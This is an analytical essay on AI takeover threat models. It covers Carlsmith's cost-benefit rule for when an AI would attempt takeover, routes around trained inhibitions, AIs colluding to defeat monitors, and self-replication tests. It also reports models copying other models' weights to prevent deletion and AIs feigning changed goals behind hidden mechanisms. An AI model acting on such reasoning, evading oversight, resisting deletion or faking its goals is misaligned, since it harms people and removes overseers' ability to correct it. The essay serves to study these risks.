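Carlsmith's 2025 essay illustrates these factors with an employee who could hack her company's payment system to steal $10 million and thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. Her satisfaction depends on how much she likes her job and salary. Her ambition is how much she wants $10 million that she would have to spend abroad under a false name, which may be far less than if she could spend it in her present life. Her inhibition is her reluctance to lie and steal. Her aversion to failure depends on how likely failure is to mean prison rather than just a hack that doesn't work.

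The framework becomes a rule if each factor is a number. Let B be the value of the best benign alternative, A the value of success, I the cost to the agent of the acts needed to achieve it, F the value of failure and p the probability of success. Carlsmith counts inhibition only in the cases where the plan works, so the agent attempts takeover if

p(A − I) + (1 − p)F > B

As long as success is better than failure even after subtracting I, this means that p must exceed

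(B − F)/(A − I − F)

Carlsmith gives no numbers, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose success is worth 1, the acts needed to achieve it reduce that value by 0.05, failure is worth 0, and the best benign alternative is worth 0.7. The agent attempts takeover only if its chance of success exceeds 0.7/0.95, or about 74%. If the alternative is worth only 0.1, the threshold falls to about 11%. The table shows how changing one other term at a time affects both thresholds.

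| Change from the starting values | Threshold if the alternative is worth 0.7 | Threshold if the alternative is worth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 11% |
| The acts on the way cost 0.25 | 93% | 13% |
| Failure is worth −1 | 87% | 56% |
| Success is worth 2 | 36% | 5% |

The changes in the table differ in size, so they can't be used to rank the factors. For changes of equal size, the value of the alternative matters most. Raising it by 0.01 raises both original thresholds by about 1.1 percentage points. Increasing the agent's aversion to the acts a takeover requires by the same amount raises the 74% threshold by 0.8 points but the 11% threshold by only 0.1. Making failure worse by 0.01 raises the 74% threshold by 0.3 points and the 11% threshold by 0.9. Scruples therefore restrain a fairly content agent more than one with poor prospects, and the reverse is true of fear of failure.

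The numerator, B − F, is what the agent stands to lose by trying and failing. If people intend to shut it down or retrain it anyway, its alternative may be hardly better than failure, in which case even a slim chance of success is worth taking. RobertM, commenting on Carlsmith's 2024 essay, expected advanced AIs to value their best benign alternatives at "very close to zero" because he expected almost no overlap between their values and ours. If the alternative is worth 0.01 and the other values stay as they were at the start, the threshold is about 1%. Deals between people and AIs could raise the alternative's value if the AI trusted people to keep them.

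RobertM also doubted that the alternatives to attempting a takeover would be benign. If an AI's best plan was to behave well for now, he expected it to act in ways that looked harmless but shifted power in its favour. The threshold applies to a choice made at one moment, and such an agent could keep gaining power until its chance of success made an attempt worthwhile.

### The assumption of an easy takeover

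Carlsmith used the framework to reconstruct what he calls the classic argument, which he finds in the work of Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In his version, some AIs will satisfy the conditions on planning and goals, and some will be able to take over very easily, by many routes and with a very high chance of success. Such an AI has little reason to worry about failure and can choose a route that its inhibitions allow. Takeover is then rational if it sees any extra value in having control.

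The rule shows how much the assumption matters. If the chance of success is 99% and the alternative is worth 0.7, failure must be worse than about −24 to deter the agent, or 24 times as bad as success is good. If the chance of success is only 75%, a slightly negative value for failure, −0.06, is enough.

Bostrom imagines an AI, tasked with making at least one paperclip, that takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has succeeded. The example works only if takeover has almost no downside for the AI. Suppose the AI is already 99.9% sure that the paperclip exists, and a failed takeover would destroy it. Even a perfect takeover could add only 0.1 percentage points of certainty, so the AI would need a better than 99.9% chance of success. Carlsmith similarly notes that a 1% risk of losing the paperclip would make the plan much less attractive.

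Matthew Barnett, another commenter on the 2024 essay, argued that a takeover could be easy and still not be rational. Given the costs of war and the benefits of lawful trade, an AI might calculate that conquering the world would leave it one paperclip worse off. Kokotajlo answered that the assumption of a very easy takeover already covers those costs and the risk of failure. He is right about the risk, which the rule includes in p, but an easy takeover can still be worth less than lawful trade. With the starting costs and a 99% chance of success, takeover has an expected value of about 0.94, so an agent that could get 0.95 by trading would not attempt it.

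Carlsmith thinks a superintelligence might well be capable of an easy takeover if AI capabilities rose very quickly, and he suspects that many sceptics would become much more worried if they accepted that premise. But he objects that writers often move from "power would be useful" to "the AI will try to take over" without working through whether an AI that could fail would choose to try. Even if the most dangerous AIs come later, weaker ones will face that choice first, and people may need their help to make the later ones safe.

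### Other things the agent wants

An agent can want an outcome that power would promote and still prefer, overall, not to take over. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a single paperclip but also to spend the next week with their family. Taking over the world would make them slightly surer of getting the paperclip, but it would require a month of hacking and construction. They could easily prefer to stay home, even if they had no objection to hacking.

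This matters for trained AIs because developers reward them for many things at once. The logistics agent might value on-time deliveries, accurate reports and a good relationship with the warehouse staff. A takeover that improved deliveries but sacrificed the other two would be worth less to it than to an agent that valued only deliveries. A defender of the classic argument can reply that a powerful enough AI could take over without losing the other things it values, but this assumes the AI has even more power than an ordinary takeover requires.

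An agent also has less to gain from takeover if the fighting would damage what it captures. Carlsmith gives the example of a peaceful, flourishing kingdom that someone would gladly accept as a gift but could conquer only by nuclear attack. Even a ruler with no scruples might not want the wasteland that would be left. Similarly, the logistics agent would gain little from controlling a region whose roads, warehouses and power stations had been destroyed. If the damage cut the value of success from 1 to 0.7, an agent with an alternative worth 0.7 would gain nothing from takeover even if it were certain to succeed. An agent with an alternative worth 0.1 would still attempt it if its chance of success exceeded about 14%.

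Sharing the gains has a similar effect. An AI that needs help from other AIs with different goals can expect to control less of the world afterwards. If sharing halves the value of a successful takeover to each agent, the threshold for the agent with poor prospects rises from 11% to 22%, and the agent with good prospects has no reason to join.

These considerations weaken the claim that nearly any goal makes takeover attractive, but an AI's other motives protect people only if they conflict with takeover. An AI that valued both making paperclips and solving mathematics problems might find that controlling the world's computers served both goals.

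### Ways around an inhibition

Suppose developers give an AI a firm aversion to killing people. Defenders of the classic argument reply that a capable agent will look for a plan that achieves nearly the same result without triggering the aversion. The AI might kill people in ways its learned definition of killing doesn't cover, or it might build a successor that lacks the aversion and let it do the killing. Alignment researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. Developers can't solve it just by adding more inhibitions, because an AI with too many would be useless.

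Finding such a route doesn't always make the attempt worthwhile. Suppose failure is worth 0 and success is worth 1, minus a deduction for acts the agent is averse to. A direct plan with a 90% chance of success and a deduction of 0.4 is worth 0.54. A roundabout plan with a 60% chance and a deduction of 0.05 is worth 0.57. If the agent's alternative to takeover is worth 0.1, it would choose the roundabout plan, so the inhibition would change only its method. If the alternative is worth 0.7, it would choose neither plan.

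The reply is therefore strongest when the AI has many good routes to takeover. Carlsmith thinks that if takeover required particular acts, such as hacking data centres or lying to people, fairly imprecise training against those acts might be enough. But the training would have to work in situations the AI had never met, and a strong enough desire for control could outweigh the AI's inhibition against those acts, so it wouldn't need a route that avoided them.

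What the AI is inhibited from doing also matters. An AI that objects only to lying can look for a way to take control using true but misleading statements. One that objects to controlling people without their consent would have a reason to object to every method of takeover, though it might misunderstand what counts as consent.

### Control over motives and options

By February 2025, Carlsmith had broadened the framework from takeover to "going rogue", meaning seeking power in ways that people did not intend. He admitted that some of his earlier work had left instrumental convergence too vague, because finding one motive that favours power is not enough. The new version separates the "pay-out" of a successful attempt from the "path" to it, which allows for an agent that wants the result but hates what it would have to do to get it.

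It also distinguishes motivation control, which shapes what an AI wants, from option control, which shapes what it can do. Carlsmith thinks AI researchers have focused too much on two extremes: an AI that people could trust with any amount of power, and restraints that would hold even if the AI had the worst possible motives. Societies usually prevent crime by combining both kinds of control, teaching children that theft is wrong and making it hard to get away with. Under the rule, an AI with moderate scruples and a decent alternative to takeover might be safe if its chance of success was 50%, though not if it was 95%.

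This combination depends on people keeping the AI's options limited. Carlsmith uses "global vulnerability" to mean that humanity keeps its power only because it succeeds in restricting AIs, or because AIs with a real chance of disempowering people choose not to try. He thinks people may be able to avoid a single AI that could easily take over alone, since the first superintelligence would arrive in a world that already had many slightly weaker AIs. Some of them could monitor it or strengthen computer security. But people would then depend on those AIs too, so he considers global vulnerability much harder to avoid.

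Several AIs could defeat these safeguards by working together, for example if a monitoring system approved actions it recognised as dangerous. They could also go rogue independently. Carlsmith's 2021 report describes misaligned AIs that behave well until others have disrupted civilisation enough to change their calculations. Suppose an AI needs a 74% chance of success to make a takeover attempt worthwhile but has only a 50% chance, so it does nothing. Another company's AI then goes rogue, and the disorder raises the first AI's chance to 60% and lowers the value of not making an attempt from 0.7 to 0.3. The first AI now needs only about a 32% chance, so it has reason to join in, even though its goals and scruples haven't changed.

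### Probabilities for the whole argument

The risk of an AI catastrophe depends on more than whether takeover would be worthwhile for a particular agent. Carlsmith's 2021 report divided the question of how likely a catastrophe is into six premises and gave each a rough subjective probability, conditional on the earlier ones, for the period up to 2070. The premises concern AIs that can plan, understand the uses of power, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy.

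Multiplying his figures gave about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces humanity's long-term potential. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters, whom it had selected for their accuracy, to assess the same premises. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives their combined estimates as of May 2023. Experts who reviewed the report, including Tarsney, Kokotajlo and Thorstad, also gave estimates. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* criticises the formal arguments.

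| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Tarsney | Thorstad | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building such AIs becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 55% | 75% | 77% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| AIs that won't seek unintended power are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 58% | 50% | 0.1% | 75% |
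| Some AIs in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 40% | 30% | 90% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all people | 40% | 5% | 50% | 0.5% | 95% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 80% | 98% | 98% |
| Overall estimate | About 5% | 1% | 3.5% | 0.00002% | 65% |

Thorstad's overall estimate is very low largely because of the third premise, which he gave a probability of only 0.1%. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Ben Garfinkel gave the same premise 15% and observed that the support for it rests largely on instrumental convergence, a thesis about what AIs would have reason to do. Carlsmith's later framework bears directly on that thesis, because it shows how an AI with flawed objectives might still decide that seeking power isn't worth it.

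The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the others. They disagreed with him most, proportionally, about whether trillion-dollar failures would grow into the disempowerment of nearly everyone, which they gave a 5% chance and he gave 40%. Replacing only that estimate with his would multiply the product of their estimates by eight, from about 0.2% to 1.7%. The disagreement is therefore largely about how hard complete takeover would be once AIs had begun to seek power.

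Multiplying the premises' probabilities can also mislead. The superforecasters' figures imply only about 0.2%, but their direct estimate was 1%. Kokotajlo's figures multiply to about 44%, well below his overall 65%. Forecasters may not fully imagine that all the earlier premises have come true, or may hesitate to give any premise a probability close to 100%, and either tendency lowers the product. Carlsmith also noted that AIs could cause a catastrophe even if some of the six premises are false.

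Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters' estimates. Their written arguments had not changed his mind much, and he thought their record was less proven on events decades away. He also considered the final premise partly a matter of ethics, on which forecasting skill gives no special authority. On a separate question, the superforecasters still gave a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070.

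## Practical obstacles to total takeover

The superforecasters thought it much less likely than Carlsmith did that power-seeking AIs would disempower nearly everyone. A takeover could fail because people fight back, or later because the AI cannot keep itself running. An AI needs processors, electricity and spare parts, and for now people supply all of them.

### An agent that can break down

Mark Neyer, who had worked on data centre reliability at Google, argued in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"* (2022) that this dependence might make an AGI "extremely gentle". He was objecting to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, whose agent is all-knowing, disembodied and free from decay.

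Neyer grants that correcting any one of these simplifications would change little. An agent with incomplete knowledge could gather information as another resource, and an agent that only had to deal with decay would just grow more slowly. But a real AGI would have parts that fail and would not know for certain what it needs to replace them.

The simplest danger is hardware failure. If one of the logistics agent's processors fails, the agent needs a manufacturer to make a new one, a shipping route to deliver it and a technician to install it. It can't tell how secure each of these is, and a distant trade dispute could end the supply of that chip.

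The agent might also destroy something it depends on. If it dismantles a power station for scrap metal, it loses its electricity. If it protects the station, it has to work out whether it also needs the station's workers and the town that feeds them. Neyer suspects that tracing all these dependencies may be too hard to compute. He expects the agent to be cautious, because it gives up only a few resources and perhaps some ground to rivals by sparing something useless, while taking something vital could kill it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent would gain 1 unit by dismantling a factory but lose 200 if the factory were vital. It should leave the factory alone if the chance that the factory is vital is more than about 0.5%.

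Growth adds to the problem because it gives the agent more equipment to monitor. Neyer imagines a broken sensor that leads the agent to start a huge mining project over an empty hole.

An agent could try to protect itself by running copies in other data centres, but each copy would receive different information and run on hardware that can fail, so two copies might each conclude that the other is damaged. The original could build a kill switch into its copy, but this helps only if the original never goes wrong. Neyer concludes that the agent's safest course may be to support all the complex agents around it, including people. He thinks Waser's claim that intelligent agents tend towards ethical behaviour therefore still holds, at least for agents that are fragile and ignorant.

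### What the replies leave standing

Richard Ngo, first author of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, replied that this was a good argument against suddenly killing people but not against gradually automating their work. Automation happens anyway as machines become cheaper, and it reduces people's say over the future, which would suit an AI whose goals conflict with theirs. Ngo added that many rulers who needed cheap labour had enslaved people rather than treating them gently.

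Neyer largely accepted the point about automation and said that an AI would keep people alive and working until it could replace them. He answered the point about slavery by saying that an AI would need a single world government to enslave people, because free states would otherwise attack its hardware. This is partly convincing while chip production depends on suppliers in many countries. But an AI that controlled enough territory to supply and defend itself could use forced labour there without ruling everyone else.

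Another commenter, Donald Hobson, argued that the dependence would be temporary. He imagined an AI that earns money online and quietly builds a workforce of robots while people still maintain its computers. The robots could be ten times slower than people, as long as they were reliable and could make more robots. Neyer doubted that this would be worth the expense, since a human runs on about 90 watts, heals on its own, and can unplug a cable as well as debug a neural network. Hobson replied that people need food, and that crops capture sunlight only about a tenth as well as solar panels do. Cost may not be the deciding factor, because an agent that feared shutdown would have reason to pay more for workers that couldn't refuse its orders.

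Hobson also found that Neyer inconsistently treats other agents as so helpful that an AI would support people who don't share its goals, yet so dangerous that it would fear an exact copy of itself. One possible defence is that a design flaw could disable every copy at once but leave people unharmed. *Living with AGI*, a forum essay, discusses this reason for an AGI to keep people as a backup, but describes that outcome as unlikely. Even if an AGI did keep people, a small captive population might be enough. People may also want to switch the agent off, which is a danger that a copy with the same goals does not pose.

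Neyer's argument holds only as a claim about timing. An agent that understood its position would not destroy the people who maintain it before it had replacements, but it could still take control of them. In *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?*, Brennan-Marquez points out that people could eradicate bees but protect them because they pollinate crops. This shows that a much stronger party may protect a weaker one it relies on, but beekeepers also house bees in boxes and take their honey, so this protection is compatible with domination.

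The argument also assumes that the agent understands what it depends on. A third commenter, Aaro Salosensaari, described an AI that wrongly believes it can run the chip industry better than the existing economy does, and acts on this belief. The AI might eventually stop working, but only after wrecking the economy people depend on.

In Carlsmith's framework, an agent's dependence on people lowers its probability of success. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of overpowering people but, if it does, only a 50% chance of keeping its machines running. Its overall chance of success is 45%. That is too low for the fairly content agent in the earlier example, which required 74%, but enough for the agent with poor prospects, which required only 11%.

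### Copying software and replacing hardware

Recent evidence on whether AIs could manage without people mostly concerns software. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an AI deploying a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the programs needed to run them.

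The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a set of tasks called RepliBench to measure progress towards self-replication. The tasks cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto new machines and keeping it running there. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

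The models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and to keep their access. AISI judged them unlikely to succeed in the real world, where an AI would have to complete all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. An average over separate tasks can make the whole process look easier than it is. An AI with a 60% chance at each of four independent stages would complete all four only about 13% of the time. Repeated attempts would raise its chance of success, but also give people more chances to notice.

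Models may also be able to replicate themselves without being inclined to. The news outlet Transformer reported in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* that AISI had found no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that the results come from controlled tests and are neither a forecast nor an assessment of real-world risk.

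Other assessments were similarly cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that loss of control would require an AI to combine several capabilities over long periods in real environments, which was "beyond current systems". Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence for autonomous replication "Speculative" because the two studies they reviewed pointed in opposite directions. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of replication, and covers models only up to mid-2025. Better evidence may be hard to get because, as Uuk and colleagues note, responsible researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous abilities realistically. For example, it would be unsafe to release an AI onto the internet to see how far it spreads.

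AISI's conclusion may not hold for newer systems. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) reports that models can do both, and describes a chain of copies on machines in different places. It warns that each new generation brings self-replication closer to cheap, widely available hardware. But it notes that a rogue copy of one of the most capable models might need specialised infrastructure and far more hardware.

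Self-replication would make an AI harder to delete, because people would have to find every copy. But each copy would still depend on a machine that people built, power and repair. This dependence could take years to matter. If a tenth of an AI's processors failed each year and nobody replaced them, about a third would still work after ten years. Stockpiled parts would give the AI more time to find other workers.

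Those workers would have to learn the jobs of the technicians who replace failed parts in data centres, the engineers who service the machines in chip factories, and the line crews who repair power grids after storms. Neyer recalled that at Google it was "really, really hard" to get a robot to re-seat optical cables reliably. He said that the industry was far from building a sealed data centre that could repair everything inside it, and that people should treat the appearance of one as a warning.

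Robots have improved since he wrote this in 2022, but robots that can do most of these jobs may not be enough. Suppose an AI's survival depends on 100 different jobs, and robots have an independent 99% chance of mastering each one. They would then have only about a 37% chance of mastering all 100. An AI could improve its odds by simplifying its hardware or keeping people to do the jobs that robots cannot yet do.

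### How hard it would be to kill everyone

An AI that killed the people who maintain it would face the problem of dependence in its most severe form. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, led a 2025 study of whether an AI could cause human extinction if it tried, which he describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove it by looking for scenarios involving nuclear war, disease and climate change.

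"On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence", a RAND report, concludes that even launching all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A few thousand people could eventually revive the species, and a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000. The report still considers engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, though an AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, but industrial production of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

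Vermeer's team found that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt it as an objective, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep going after society collapsed. RAND's report, quoted by The Sociable, says that extinction by these routes is implausible unless someone is deliberately seeking it. Vermeer nevertheless thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

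These findings weigh against the idea that an AI could easily exterminate humanity, but an AI could dominate people without killing them all. A few thousand survivors of a nuclear war could rebuild the species and still be unable to challenge an AI that controlled the remaining industry. But such a war would probably destroy much of the industry the AI needed. If the AI waged it before it could maintain its own hardware, it might win and then break down. An AI that still depends on people for maintenance therefore has more reason to capture a working society than to destroy one.

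The finding that extinction must be intentional also depends on which threats RAND studied. None of its three scenarios includes an AI that, like Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent, clears people off their land to use the land's resources, until little habitable land remains.

### Whether superintelligence would remove the obstacles

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that obstacles like these would not stop a superintelligence. They think people can predict that it would win without predicting how, just as a novice can be sure of losing to a strong chess program without knowing which moves it will play. In their view, an AI with only an internet connection could begin by paying or persuading people to act for it, then develop technology that does the same work without them. Living things already build and repair themselves from common materials,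 so they see no physical law preventing a superintelligence from designing machines that do the same.

In the book's illustrative story, the AI keeps human industry going until machines can take over, which is partly consistent with Neyer's point. If the book's argument is right, people can't rely on practical obstacles for protection once a superintelligence exists. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by researchers at the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, calls for the capability to halt dangerous AI work. It describes the default course of AI development as unacceptably likely to end in extinction.

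One objection is that the physical world differs from a chessboard, where a program knows the rules and the position of every piece. An AI designing new machinery would have to discover how its materials behave. Some experiments take time however clever the experimenter is, and factories need materials that someone has to mine and deliver. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a superintelligence would learn more from each experiment and waste fewer. That would shorten the delay, but it's unclear by how much.

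A longer delay gives people and other AIs more time to respond. Suppose an AI has 1,000 robots and needs a million to replace the workers it depends on. It would need about ten months if its robots could double their number every month, but about ten years if doubling took a year. Throughout that decade, it would have to hide a growing industry or persuade people to tolerate it.

Another objection is that an AI already in control would gain little by killing people. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* guessed that doing so would increase its resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. On that estimate, even very slight concern for people might be enough to spare them. But the same commenter thought there was roughly a 50% chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths, and warned that industrial growth at full speed would wreck the human habitat.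 Keeping Earth liveable would slow the AI down, so whether it did so would depend on how much it valued speed.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a good case that the obstacles are not permanent. People are self-repairing, general-purpose workers, so such workers are physically possible. Yudkowsky and Soares give much less reason to be confident that an AI could replace people before anyone stopped it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI will kill off humanity.

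### Coalitions and human allies

An AI might avoid some of these obstacles by working with other AIs. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites research by Potter and colleagues in which models moved other models' weights to different servers to prevent their deletion. This suggests that one AI may help another survive, but that is far short of a joint plan to take power.

A coalition of AIs would rely on the same technicians, factories and power stations as a single AI, and its members would have to trust each other. Neyer's worry that copies might diverge applies even more strongly to models with different goals. Ngo said that if he were an AGI, he would trust copies of himself far more than the rest of the world, which suggests a coalition of copies would be more stable than one of rivals.

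Human allies would solve the maintenance problem more directly. A president, general or company executive who worked with an AI could provide staff, legal authority and access to existing infrastructure. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power. Coups have usually required many soldiers and officials to cooperate or at least not interfere. AI systems loyal to the plotters could replace many of these people, so fewer would have a chance to refuse.

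People who used AI to stage a coup might end up in control, with the AI merely following their orders. But one commenter on the report argued that such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AIs to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust the AIs and couldn't easily use other people to keep them under control at the same time. The commenter also suggested, more hopefully, that if AIs could take over a country on someone's instructions and then handed power to that person, this would be evidence that they were aligned with that person.

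That evidence would be stronger if the AIs could have kept the power, because a misaligned AI that still needed the new ruler's engineers might hand power over and wait. This route is less likely to break down than a coalition of AIs, but the AI would have to manage allies who might turn against it.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on human work. People influence these institutions deliberately, through voting and consumer choice, but also because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve them.

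The economic argument starts from the fact that people can buy what they want largely because someone pays them to work. Labour has received about 60% of US GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AIs do most of the work, less money will go to workers unless governments redistribute it or people own enough of the companies that profit. Each firm would still have reason to automate, because a competitor that did so could produce more cheaply.

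Governments could go through a similar change. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which draws income from sources such as oil and relies less on taxing its citizens. Its rulers have less need to educate people or give them a say in government. Even a dictator needs human police and soldiers, who may refuse orders or join an uprising. Automated security forces would weaken that restraint.

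The obvious remedies may move the problem elsewhere. A government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but citizens who once funded the state would then depend on it for money. If the state later ignored them, they could not threaten to withhold their labour or much tax revenue. Meanwhile, companies that had grown rich from automation could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

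The effects might be hard to see at first. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even become richer, but they make a shrinking share of decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because machines outbid them for land, energy and materials. Neither outcome requires a misaligned AI, since every firm's AI could do what its company asked while people lost the ability to change the system as a whole.

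This is the gradual automation that Ngo described, but no AI needs to plan it. It would also remove the obstacle Neyer relied on. If people had already handed control of power stations, factories and security forces to AI systems, an AI that later attempted a takeover would depend much less on human help.

It's less clear that people would let the process go so far. People whose AI really served them could ask it to warn them when they were losing influence and to help them organise to keep it. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to defeat many such efforts, because firms and countries that kept more human control would fall behind those that kept less. This argument is strongest where rivals can't make enforceable agreements. But a country could, for example, require human control of its police if its citizens still had enough power to pass and enforce the law.

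*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges the assumption, made in accounts of gradual disempowerment, that technological progress would continue uninterrupted while people steadily lost power. Mass unemployment could instead cause unrest or a collapse in demand that disrupted the building of data centres and chip factories. If progress stalled while machines still needed human workers, those workers would keep some of their bargaining power.

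## Bargaining, trade and law between humans and AIs

An AI that might lose a war with people, or win it and then break down, has reason to look for a deal instead. People who might lose have the same reason. Yet states have often fought wars that left both sides worse off than an agreement would have. Political scientists have a well-developed theory of why this happens, and several philosophers and AI researchers have applied it to AGI.

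### Why a better deal usually exists

In the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995, two sides want the same resources. If they fight, the winner takes whatever the war hasn't destroyed. A deal would let them divide the resources without destroying any. As long as they agree on each side's chance of winning and trust each other to keep the deal, some division gives both more than they would expect from war.

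In an example with invented numbers, people and an AI both want a stock of computing power, energy and land worth 100. The AI would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cause losses of 15 for the AI and 20 for people. The AI therefore expects 60 − 15 = 45 from war, and people expect 40 − 20 = 20. Both would do better than war under any deal that gives the AI between 45 and 80. This range is 35 wide, which equals the combined losses from fighting.

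A peaceful outcome can still be terrible for people, because an AI could dominate them without a war. If the AI had a 90% chance of winning, people would expect to end up 10 worse off by fighting than by handing over everything, so the AI could demand the whole 100 and get it.

### Disagreeing about who would win

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the model to AGIs that are roughly as capable as people and have goals that conflict with theirs. He thinks people and AIs are less likely than states to agree about the odds or to trust each other's promises.

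Suppose people put the AI's chance of winning at 0.2. They now expect 80 − 20 = 60 from war, so they offer the AI at most 40. The AI, which still puts its chance at 0.6, won't accept less than 45, so no deal is possible. If people had put the AI's chance at 0.3, they would have offered up to 50, and the two sides could have made a deal. War becomes unavoidable in this example only when the two estimates differ by more than 0.35, because the gap between the shares they expect to win is then larger than their combined losses from fighting.

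Goldstein gives many reasons to expect large disagreements. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a war against humans. Such a war would have no precedent, and much of it might take place on computer networks. Biological weapons might not affect an AI. People also poorly understand the training process that produces an AI's plans, and the AI may behave differently in situations it hasn't met before.

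Even if the outcome is hard to predict, both sides might find it equally hard and settle on similar odds. Goldstein accepts this, but he thinks AIs and people may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. He also expects many people to assume that AIs will always be docile, and someone who is certain of victory sees no reason to negotiate.

Each side also has reason to bluff about its strength. A strong AI could try to prove that it isn't bluffing, for example by breaking into a well-defended network, but people could then repair the weakness it had used, which would reduce its advantage. Goldstein recommends better tests of AI capabilities, research into how AI systems reach their decisions, and war games. These would help people correct their estimates of an AI's strength without relying on what it chose to show them.

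### A deal the AI cannot promise to keep

Two sides that agree about the odds can still fight if the odds are about to change. Suppose the stake is now 100 a year for five years, and the winner of a war takes the whole stake for the remaining years. The war still costs the AI 15 and people 20. The AI's chance of winning is 0.6 in the first year and 0.95 after that.

| Choice in the first year | People expect | The AI expects |
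|---|---|---|
| Fight at once | 180 | 285 |
| Split every year's stake 40 to 60 | 200 | 300 |
| Wait, and let the AI set the terms after the first year | At most 100 | At least 400 |

Both sides prefer the 40–60 split to fighting immediately. But after the first year, the AI could expect 365 from a war over the remaining stake of 400, while the split would give it only 240. People would then expect nothing from fighting, so the AI could demand everything that was left. Even if people bargained as well as possible, they would keep only 35 of the 400, bringing their total to 135. They do better by attacking in the first year, although they know the AI would willingly promise them more.

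Political scientists call this a commitment problem. One of Goldstein's examples is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. He expects AIs to gain strength more suddenly than states do. Models improve as developers use more data and computing power, and some abilities have appeared abruptly. AIs might also speed up the development of their successors.

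The speed of the change matters as well as its size. Goldstein cites Fearon's argument that rational parties may be able to avoid war by bargaining if the shift is gradual. In the illustration, suppose the AI's chance of winning rose from 0.6 to 0.95 in four equal yearly steps. If people received slightly more than 75 in the first year, 57.5 in the second, 40 in the third and 7.5 in the fourth, they would never do better by fighting, and the AI would also prefer these terms to war every year. However, people would have almost nothing by the fifth year, so a slow shift might prevent a war but still leave them disempowered.

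Goldstein proposes limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, and the example supports him. If the AI's chance of winning rose suddenly but only to 0.75, people could take all of the first year's stake and would then be strong enough to keep a fair share of the rest. Such a limit would be difficult to negotiate with an AI that is already powerful. Goldstein points out that accepting an off-switch would make an AI weaker. It might then be unable to hold people to what they had offered in return.

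### Becoming an agent that others can trust

The AI in the example loses 15 because nobody believes its promise to accept 60 a year. It would gain by changing itself into an agent that keeps its promises even when breaking them would benefit it. Bostrom described an agent that adopts promise-keeping as a new final goal, and the same reasoning applies to other changes. An AI that cared only about delivering parcels might make itself care somewhat about its managers' welfare if this made them willing to leave it running. Judged by its original goal, the change would be worthwhile if it led to more deliveries.

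An agent has reason to give up part of its goal to win others' trust only if it cares how they will treat it and they can see at least part of what it values. An AI that expected to become far stronger than everyone else would have little need for anyone's trust. Among many AIs of similar strength, each might have to give up more and more of its original goal to remain an acceptable partner. Most goals would not survive unchanged in such an environment, even if the orthogonality thesis is true.

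The harder condition is that others can see the change. An AI that only pretends to have new goals can make the same announcement as one that has really changed. An AI might also really change its goals but leave a hidden mechanism to restore the old ones once it was safe to do so. People would need to inspect how the system makes decisions and know that the system they inspected was the one that would later act.

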